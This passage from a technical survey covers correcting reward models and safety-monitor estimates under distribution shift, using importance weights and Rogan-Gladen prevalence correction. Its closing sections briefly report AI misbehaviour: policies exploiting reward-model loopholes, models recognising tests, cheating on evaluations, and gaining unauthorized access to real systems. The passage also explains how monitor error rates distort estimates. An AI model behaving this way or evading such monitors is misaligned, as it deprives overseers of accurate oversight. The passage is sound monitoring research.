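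With each group's own frequencies, the standard deviation fell to 1.6 points, but the average stayed at roughly 4% to 5%. Matching the reference texts made the groups more comparable without removing the error they had in common. Wu and Yao attribute this remaining share to human wording that happens to resemble AI text. It could also reflect errors in the model, which treats words as if they occurred independently.

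The same bias affected estimates for 2025, when AI was actually in use. The pooled frequencies gave higher estimates of AI use than the group-specific frequencies did for the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, and lower estimates for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Wu and Yao don't claim that their estimates are free of bias, and nobody knows the true shares for 2025, so only the test on older papers shows directly that the group-specific frequencies work better.

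This resembles local covariate shift. The pooled method treats "human" as a single class, but that class contains many groups with different habits, and its make-up changes whenever someone applies the method to a particular country or field. Human writers in preference data may differ just as much. A classifier that learned human writing from StackExchange answers could misjudge how many responses on a more casual forum are human-written.

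A developer can run the same test on text from before a model's release, or on responses from server logs that exclude the model. Wu and Yao's results suggest doing this separately for each language, topic and group of users, because an average can hide large differences in error between groups.

### What carries over to preference responses

The mechanism behind the errors doesn't depend on the kind of text, so it applies here too. The tests also give good reason to expect corrections to help most when the source shares have changed a lot and each source's responses only moderately.

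The size of these errors doesn't carry over to response sources, because the review classifier had to learn sentiment from word counts and was only about 85% accurate, while a source classifier can separate different companies' models far more accurately. Sun and colleagues' classifier for four small chat models offers a rough comparison. Its error rate rose from 3.7% on UltraChat prompts to 10.1% on LmsysChat prompts. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other models, a correction based on the UltraChat rate would underestimate the share of a model with half of the LmsysChat traffic by about two points. If all the additional mistakes went to a single model, that model's share would be overestimated by six to seven points. Both errors are well below EM's 20-point error on book reviews.

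New model versions could cause errors at least as large as those on reviews. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the same kind of classifier assigned 28% of texts from later versions to the wrong family. If it assigned most of those texts to the same wrong family, that family's estimated share could be more than 20 percentage points too high.

The estimators' ranking may not carry over to deployment either. González and colleagues tested only two classes, and all six methods used a simple classifier with fairly well-calibrated probabilities. A deployment may have a dozen sources, several of them nearly identical, and a neural classifier whose confidence is less reliable on new prompts.

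Researchers could run the same experiment on chat responses without human labels, because they know which model produced each response. They would train a source classifier on responses to one set of prompts, mix responses to another set in known proportions, and compare the six estimators. Repeating the test with later versions of the same models would show how much error a model update causes. To connect the results to reward models, they would also need human preferences between responses from different sources, since an error in the estimated mixture matters most when the reward model is much better at judging some sources than others.

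## Correcting a reward model with estimated proportions

A developer can use an estimate of the deployment mixture to forecast the reward model's accuracy, retrain the model for the new mixture, and decide which responses to label next. How much this helps depends on how badly reward models do on unfamiliar responses, which several groups have measured.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that judges English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

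| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. Calibration was worst when they altered the responses moderately, because accuracy then fell faster than confidence. When the responses were badly garbled, confidence fell too. A new model version is more like a moderate change, so a developer can't count on low confidence to reveal a drop in accuracy. But translation and random words are crude substitutes for a change in the source of the responses.

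Later studies mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a language model, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. The policy's responses change as it learns. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, with the common reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The policies were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy had different base models or different training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's prompts correlated negatively with how much the policy improved. Accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted improvement much better.

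In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues used language models as judges to supply the reward. Judges trained on the policy's own responses produced better policies than judges trained on other responses, and did better than a larger model with no such training. In one test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 79.2% accuracy on ordinary test data trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version of the same judge. The paper hypothesizes that the shift in the policy's responses may explain such results.

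Responses from a new source don't always make a reward model less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the fifth model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. Every question had a known correct answer, which may make calibration easier to transfer than it would be for open-ended chat. A developer still has to measure the reward model's accuracy on each source.

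### Why the training mixture affects the fitted reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that wrote the compared responses, even with unlimited data. A reward model gives each response a single score, which, like a chess rating, depends on the opponents it was earned against. A pairwise preference model, which predicts the winner from both responses together, depends far less on the training mixture.

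The mixture doesn't matter if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the reward model can represent the right scores, and the data cover every kind of response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes, more realistically, that the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly. The version that best fits the old policy's responses then generally differs from the one that best fits the new policy's.

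For example, suppose a reward model can learn only whether to favour the longer or the shorter response. People prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs from model A, which tends to write too little, and in 40% of pairs from model B, which tends to write too much. If model A supplies 80% of the training pairs and model B supplies the rest, people prefer the longer response in 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64% of pairs, so the reward model learns to favour longer responses.

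In deployment, model B supplies 80% of the pairs. The longer response now wins only 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is below chance. Training with the new proportions would make it favour shorter responses, raising its overall accuracy to 54% but lowering its accuracy on model A's pairs from 70% to 30%. A reward model that could detect when a response was too long would avoid this trade-off, and changing the proportions would do little for it. Reweighting should therefore help most when the reward model is too simple for the task.

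### Forecasting accuracy from the estimated shares

A developer can forecast the reward model's accuracy without new labels by using the estimated shares in the weighted sum that gave 66.6% for the three-source example. Errors in the shares have little effect on the forecast because the reward model's accuracies on the three sources differ by at most 15 points. With 1,000 deployment responses and a known confusion matrix, uncertainty in the shares adds a standard error of about 0.3 points. Measuring the accuracies on 500 held-out comparisons per source adds a larger error, about 1.3 points.

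The forecast assumes that accuracy on each source stays the same. If the reward model's accuracy on model B's responses fell from 60% to 50%, true overall accuracy would be 61.6%, but the forecast would still be 66.6%.

### Weights for pairs of sources

To retrain the reward model for the deployment mixture, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by an importance weight. Since a comparison involves two responses, the weight belongs to a pair of sources, s and t:

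w(s, t) = q(s, t) / p(s, t)

Here p(s, t) is the share of training comparisons between those two sources, and q(s, t) is their share in deployment. The weighted loss for one comparison is

−w(s, t) log σ( r(u, y₊) − r(u, y₋) ),

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other one.

If responses are paired at random in both training and deployment, w(s, t) is the product of the two sources' own weights, which were 0.4 for human writers, 1.0 for model A and 2.5 for model B. But when a developer picks the best of several answers from one model, both responses in a pair come from the same source. The table shows the weights for each case, with random pairing in training.

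| Kind of pair | Training share | Deployment share, random pairing | Weight | Deployment share, same source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human responses | 25% | 4% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Two from model A | 9% | 9% | 1.0 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Two from model B | 4% | 25% | 6.25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Human and model A | 30% | 12% | 0.4 | 0% | 0 |
| Human and model B | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Models A and B | 12% | 30% | 2.5 | 0% | 0 |

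Model B writes half of the responses in both deployments, so the developer can't tell from the estimated source shares which set of weights to use. The developer has to know how deployment pairs the responses, or run the source classifier on both responses in each pair and estimate the share of each kind of pair. Estimating those shares requires a confusion matrix measured on pairs, since two responses to the same rewriting task may both be hard to attribute.

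The invariance assumption must now hold for each kind of pair, and it must cover annotators' judgments as well as the text. If new guidelines change which response annotators prefer, weights based on sources will not correct the old labels.

### Why large weights make training noisier

A comparison with a weight of 12.5 counts as much as 12.5 ordinary ones, and so does any mistake the annotator made on it. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For a developer with 10,000 training comparisons, the weights for random pairing give an effective sample size of about 3,800. The weights for same-source pairs reduce it to about 1,350, because 400 comparisons between model B's responses carry half of the total weight.

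Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the weighted reward model exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W R + W C √( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

where N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R measures how flexible the reward model is. Doubling the largest weight doubles the second term, and the developer would need four times as many comparisons to bring it back down.

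Developers can limit the noise by capping the weights, as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) does, or by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, a weight of 12.5 becomes 3.5. Either change means the reward model is no longer trained for the exact deployment mixture, but this compromise is often worthwhile because the estimated weights already contain errors.

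### Existing methods for reweighting preference data

Ackermann and colleagues give every comparison its own weight. The same policy wrote both responses in each training pair, so the weight is a product of two ratios:

w = [ π_new(y₊ | u) / π_old(y₊ | u) ] × [ π_new(y₋ | u) / π_old(y₋ | u) ]

Here π(y | u) is the probability that a policy gives response y to prompt u. A developer can calculate both ratios for existing comparisons without collecting new responses or labels. In the experiments, the researchers trained the policy in stages of 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model with new weights between stages.

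On a summarization task, a small Pythia model trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For a Qwen model, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%. The gains on a chatbot task were about three points. A larger reward model judged the outputs in place of humans.

The reweighted reward model may account for only part of these gains. PPO usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Ackermann and colleagues also updated that starting point at each stage. In a separate experiment with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the updated penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The difference between the last two, about four points, is not much larger than the standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs of ordinary PPO.

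The weights were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. Ratios for whole responses can be far larger than 1,000, since each is a product of one factor per token, but even a ratio of 10⁵⁰ becomes only 1.12. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a reward model would do with weights that differed substantially.

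This method needs the old policy's probability for every training response, which a developer can't calculate for human writers or most proprietary models. Source weights are cruder because they treat all of a source's responses alike, but they require only source labels and estimated shares. They also stay within a narrower range than ratios multiplied over hundreds of tokens.

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies weights to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its method, IW-DPO, needs a small labelled sample of deployment comparisons. It summarizes each comparison by its current loss or by the two rewards implied by the language model's probabilities. It then weights each training comparison by how many times as common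 such values are in the deployment sample as in the training data, and recalculates the weights as training proceeds.

In one test, the training data contained both harmful and harmless responses, all of them helpful, and deployment contained only the harmless kind. Across three such tests, Lodkaew and colleagues report a win rate about 4% higher than with ordinary DPO. The gain was smaller when preferences changed from those of American to Indian culture, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. Exact weights would also give the deployment share of each source, but weights based only on losses or rewards may not, because responses from different sources can have the same loss or reward.

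Developers should be careful about using a DPO-trained model as a reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested reward models on responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had received further preference training. The reward model implied by DPO was consistently less accurate than one trained separately.

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose for a mixture response shift, DoRA, changes the loss used to train the policy. It trains a classifier for each component of the training mixture to estimate the probability c that a response comes from the target distribution of human-preferred responses. It turns this into a ratio, c / (1 − c), multiplied by the relative size of the two groups. It then divides each response's ratio by its component's training share and averages the results over the n responses to a prompt. This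 gives a factor h for that prompt, and the training loss is

λ log mean( exp( h × loss / λ ) ).

The exponential emphasizes prompts on which the policy does badly, while h reduces the influence of prompts whose responses look unlike the target. A smaller λ strengthens this emphasis. A classifier output near 1 would otherwise produce a very large ratio, so Zhu and colleagues add 1/n to the denominator.

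DoRA was tested with three training methods that learn from four responses per prompt, two from an existing dataset and two from a Mistral model. The largest gain was with the LIRE method on a dialogue dataset, where the win rate, the share of responses that GPT-4o preferred to the reference, rose from 72.8% to 84.0%. Using the weights alone raised it to 80.8%, while emphasizing difficult prompts alone lowered it to 65.0%. On summaries, however, the same model's win rate with LIRE fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

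Adding DoRA to a version of DPO trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses, also slightly lowered its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from several distributions, while DoRA assumes a single one. The classifiers learned to separate preferred responses from the others, so they had no clear target source to recognize. But the drop is small enough to be chance, and DoRA raised LIRE's win rate from 28.7% to 31.3% on the same data.

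Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, found that after reinforcement learning, their reward model gave nearly equal scores to most pairs of the policy's responses. Their method, MetaRM, uses unlabelled responses from the current policy to restore the differences:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, and adjust the reward model slightly so that their scores are further apart.
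2. Calculate how the adjusted reward model should change to fit the original human comparisons better.
3. Apply that change to the reward model as it was before the adjustment.

The original comparisons then get more weight if learning from them also spreads out the scores of the new responses. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. However, a reward model could spread out the scores while ranking the responses in the wrong order. Dou and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy stayed about the same during training, but they measured this on the original kind of comparison. The improvement in the policies is indirect evidence that the reward model mostly ranked the new responses correctly.

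None of these methods estimates the source proportions in deployment:

| Method | What it reweights | What determines the weights | Deployment mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA, by Zhu and colleagues | The policy's training loss | Classifiers and the known training shares | Chosen in advance: only human-preferred responses |
| IW-DPO, by Lodkaew and colleagues | The DPO loss | A small labelled deployment sample | No estimate of source shares |
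| Off-policy correction, by Ackermann and colleagues | The reward model's loss | The old and new policies' probabilities | One known policy |
| MetaRM, by Dou and colleagues | The reward model's loss, indirectly | Unlabelled responses from the current policy | One known policy |

The closest match to training a reward model for a chosen mixture is *Beyond IPS* (2026), from online advertising. It weights a reward model's loss so that the old data approximate a mixture of several candidate policies, but it sets the policies' shares equal by hand. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) applies EM to language models' outputs under label shift, but its classes are the possible answers to a decision, not the sources of responses.

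No published study appears to estimate source proportions for a deployed reward model, or to use such estimates to correct one. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues recommends monitoring score distributions, rejection rates, disagreement between verifiers, and responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support, but its advice doesn't include monitoring source proportions.

### Responses that no training source produced

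Importance weights only change how much the existing comparisons count. If a source has no training comparisons, there is nothing to reweight, and computing its weight would require dividing by zero. A policy can become such a source during reinforcement learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reward model has to extrapolate when the policy finds styles, formats or loopholes that were rare in the training data.

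In theory, Ackermann and colleagues can always calculate their ratios, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice, the training data may not include the responses with the largest ratios. Suppose the old policy used a certain style in one response per million, and the new policy uses it in half of its responses. The correct weight for those responses is 500,000. But a training set of 100,000 comparisons probably contains none of them, so the developer never sees the large weight that would have been a warning.

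Estimated source shares can also hide the problem. A classifier that wasn't trained on the new policy's responses may assign most of them to an earlier version. The developer would then give more weight to comparisons of the earlier version's responses, even though none of them contains the new style. Reinforcement learning also steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model can be less accurate on the new responses than their similarity to the old ones would suggest.

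A small experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that similarity to the training data does not by itself make scores reliable. Three reward models disagreed more when a policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data. However, the experiment compared only three settings, and disagreement would rise in perfect order with closeness by chance one time in six.

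### Deciding which responses to label

When the old data don't cover some responses, the remedy is to collect new comparisons, as Nie and colleagues found when they added the newest batch to their training data.

Estimated shares help a developer decide where to spend a labelling budget. In the three-source example, the reward model is wrong on 33.4% of deployment comparisons. Model B accounts for 0.5 × 40 = 20 of those percentage points, model A for 8.4 and human writers for 5. The developer should therefore start by labelling comparisons from model B, even though the reward model is also wrong on more than a quarter of the others. This is only a starting point, because people disagree about some comparisons and no amount of data will remove those errors. The developer can find out where more labels are worth buying by labelling a small batch from each source and checking how much accuracy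 improves.

Theory supports collecting labels on responses similar to those in deployment, but it doesn't determine how many to collect from each source. The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) depends on how well the reward model fits its training data and how far the policy has moved from that data. New labels can reduce both terms, and labels on the policy's own responses reduce the second.

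Unlabelled responses from new sources may also be useful. *PerSPL* (2026) trained reward models on labelled comparisons of responses from six models and added unlabelled responses. Across ten runs, the unlabelled responses improved overall accuracy even when they all came from two models absent from the labelled comparisons. *PerSPL* reversed 20% of the preference labels because accuracy with clean labels was already near its ceiling, so the benefit could be smaller when the labels are good.

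If the developer generates the new responses from a known model version, it already knows their source labels. It can then use the same batch to improve the reward model and update the source classifier's confusion matrix.

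## Estimating how often a monitored behaviour occurs

The two-class correction from disease screening can also estimate how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as breaking a rule. Here the test is a monitor, such as a small classifier or a language model used as a judge, which flags each response that seems to show the behaviour. The two classes are the responses that show the behaviour (positives) and those that don't (negatives).

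### Correcting the flagged rate

The detection rate is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. In these terms, the correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who wrote the 1978 paper on screening tests.

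Suppose a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, and 1% of responses show the behaviour. The monitor flags 0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.88% of responses, nearly three times the true rate. The correction gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flagged rate is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. For this monitor, false positives and missed cases cancel out when the true rate is about 16.7%.

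### Why rare behaviours depend on the false-positive rate

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The table shows what happens if the monitor's error rates change in deployment but the operator keeps using the old ones. The behaviour's true rate is 1% in every row.

| Change in deployment | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 1.00% |
| False-positive rate rises from 2% to 3% | 3.87% | 2.1% |
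| False-positive rate falls from 2% to 1% | 1.89% | −0.1% |
| Detection rate falls from 90% to 80% | 2.78% | 0.89% |

When 1% of responses show the behaviour, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate doubles the estimate, while a ten-point fall in the detection rate hardly changes it. This is because the detection rate affects only that 1%, whereas false positives can come from the other 99%. The operator can notice a fall in the false-positive rate because it produces a negative estimate, which is impossible, but can't distinguish a rise from a real increase in misbehaviour.

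Individual flags are also less trustworthy when the behaviour is rare. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the share of flags that are correct, which is the detection rate times the true rate, divided by the flagged rate. At a true rate of 10%, the monitor flags 10.8% of responses, and 9 / 10.8 = 83% of the flags are correct. At 1%, it flags 2.88% of responses, and only 0.9 / 2.88 = 31% of the flags are correct, even though its detection and false-positive rates have not changed.

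*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which one labelled negative greatly changes the estimate. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 women without HIV. Correcting for that study's error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the estimate would have been about 5.7%, and with one more it would have been negative.

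Researchers faced the same problem in early 2020 with a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that varying the detection rate between 80% and 95% didn't affect the estimate, while lowering the assumed false-positive rate by one percentage point raised the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points. The data could not rule out a prevalence of zero. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, allowed for uncertainty in the error rates and got a 95% interval of 0.27% to 3.63% for prevalence.

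### How many labelled negatives the operator needs

Write π for the true rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. If the operator measures f on m₀ labelled negatives and d on m₁ labelled positives, and runs the monitor on n deployment responses, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ flagged × (1 − flagged) / n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f) / m₀ + π² d(1 − d) / m₁ ] / (d − f)²

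The first term shrinks as the monitor reads more responses, which is cheap. For a rare behaviour, the third term is tiny because it contains π². With 100 labelled positives, it contributes a standard error of only 0.03 points in the example. That leaves the second term, which depends on the number of labelled negatives:

| Labelled negatives | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 points |
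| 1,000 | 0.5 points |
| 4,000 | 0.25 points |
| 25,000 | 0.1 points |

An approximate 95% interval around the true rate of 1% runs from 0.5% to 1.5% with 4,000 labelled negatives, but with only 100 the operator can hardly tell whether the behaviour occurs at all.

The operator could instead skip the monitor and label random deployment responses by hand. About 1,600 of them would give the same standard error of 0.25 points, so the correction needs more labels here than a plain count does. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone for the same labelling budget. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction's main advantage is that the operator can reuse the same labelled negatives next week if the error rates stay the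 same, whereas a random sample has to be labelled afresh.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two classes. For this monitor, the rule gives about 15 negatives for each positive, while minimizing the variance directly gives about 46. The results differ because the rule assumes the flagged rate is close to the true rate, and here the flagged rate is almost three times the true rate. For rare behaviours, the operator should therefore label even more negatives than the rule gives.

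### Correcting rates reported by language-model judges

Developers often report the share of responses that a judge marks as correct or harmful without correcting for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues tested such a correction on win rates for six chat models, using 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's error rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

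*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compare the same formula with other methods. One alternative adds the judge's average mistake on labelled data to the rate at which the judge flags the behaviour, as did the earlier method for monitoring errors with a few labels. Fiedler (below) and others find this alternative less noisy than the formula, but it requires labelled data that resemble current deployment.

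If half of the labelled responses show the behaviour, the example monitor flags 46% of the labelled set, which is 4 points too low. Adding 4 points to the 2.88% flagged in deployment gives 6.9%, but the true rate there is 1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%, because it depends on the error rates within each class and not on how common the classes are.

Those error rates can differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator of the correction (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate, but the results were:

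| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| A refined version of the average-mistake method | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates between models made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval did not reveal the problem. An operator who measures a monitor's error rates on one model version and reuses them for the next could likewise misidentify which version misbehaves more. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A small difference does not prove that sharing the error rates is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included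 zero, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were nearly tied.

A judge that misses most cases can make a behaviour look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of known failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch. The paper concludes that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels. The one-in-five figure can't supply that limit because it counts patterns of failure, not individual turns. If the judge reliably caught 20% of failures on individual turns, no flags in 1,000 turns would suggest a true rate below about 1.5%.

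### Prevalence measurement at Pinterest

Platforms have begun to measure prevalence this way only recently. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, wrote that the literature had not yet discussed any use of quantification in monitoring online content. Since January 2026, Pinterest has run a system that estimates how often users see certain kinds of content, such as AI-generated images, in about 100 A/B experiments a day. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, explain how it works:

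1. A cheap model scores every item for the category, and the system sorts the scores into buckets.
2. A language model labels a daily sample from the whole platform, which gives the share of each bucket that belongs to the category.
3. For each group of users in an experiment, the system multiplies these shares by the fraction of views in each bucket and adds up the results.

The daily sample deliberately includes more high-scoring items. Otherwise about 80% of it would fall in the lowest bucket, leaving few examples in the others.

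Across roughly 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. In one experiment, the system detected a 4% relative fall in a category by comparing the groups every day, while a single round of language-model labels showed no significant change. It was less accurate on a larger change, estimating a 27% fall when the language model's labels showed 19%. The audits treat these labels as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes that the labels and the system share.

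Unlike label shift, this method assumes that the share of each bucket belonging to the category stays fixed. That share normally changes when the category becomes more or less common. For the example monitor, the two buckets are flagged and unflagged responses. At a true rate of 10%, 83.3% of flagged responses and 1.12% of unflagged responses show the behaviour. If the true rate falls to 1%, the monitor flags 2.88% of responses, and an operator who keeps the old figures gets an estimate of 0.0288 × 83.3 + 0.9712 × 1.12 = 3.5%. Pinterest limits this error over time by refreshing the labels continuously. The error can still occur between groups, and Xu and colleagues warn that the same score may mean different things for art and for home decor.

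### Behaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on misbehaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They had a new model write the next response in conversations with an earlier model, and used GPT-5 as a judge to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real traffic.

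The predicted and observed rates were strongly correlated, but one prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses web search as a calculator, was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and less to changes in users' conversations.

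These rates come from the judge's outputs, which the researchers acknowledge "may be imperfect". Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but doesn't show that either is accurate. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would add about 10 flags per 100,000 responses. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, an operator would need to run the judge on about 30,000 responses labelled as not showing the behaviour and get no flags.

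Outside researchers usually can't see such traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The predictions were typically within a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT traffic, but much worse for behaviours related to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

### Why error rates from tests may not hold in deployment

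A change in users' prompts can alter a monitor's error rates, as it can a source classifier's. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers to ordinary questions and 6% of harmless fiction. If fiction's share of harmless responses rises from 20% in the test data to 40% in deployment, the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3%, which doubles the estimate in the example. The remedy is again to measure the error rates separately for each type of prompt.

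The detection rate can change too. Test examples of misbehaviour often come from people trying to provoke it, and may be more obvious than cases in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Their behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour in deployment.

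Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on labelled data also apply to the data they are studying. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. The judge's error rates came from 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper describes it as plausible but untested that the rates apply to such pairs.

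### Labelling responses from deployment

An operator who can label some deployment responses doesn't have to rely on old error rates. One way is to label samples of the flagged and unflagged responses separately, then weight the results by the size of each group:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flagged responses with the behaviour + unflagged rate × share of unflagged responses with the behaviour

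In the example, labelling 300 flagged and 3,000 unflagged responses would give a standard error of about 0.1 points. A single random sample of all responses would need about 10,800 labels to be as precise. Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately remains valid if the monitor's error rates have changed, as long as both samples are random and the labels are correct.

When a behaviour is extremely rare, even a sample of thousands of unflagged responses will probably contain no cases. The operator can still check the flagged responses, but the confirmed cases give only a lower limit on the true number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and evaluation, for cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million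 transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Almost every flag from the first scan was therefore a false alarm for this purpose, and the flagged rate of 1.9% would have been useless as an estimate of how often such incidents occurred.

AISI likewise describes its monitor's counts of cheating in tests as lower limits, because the monitor may miss cases. This holds only if false positives are rare, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them. The example monitor's flagged rate of 2.88% is not a lower limit, because the true rate is 1%.
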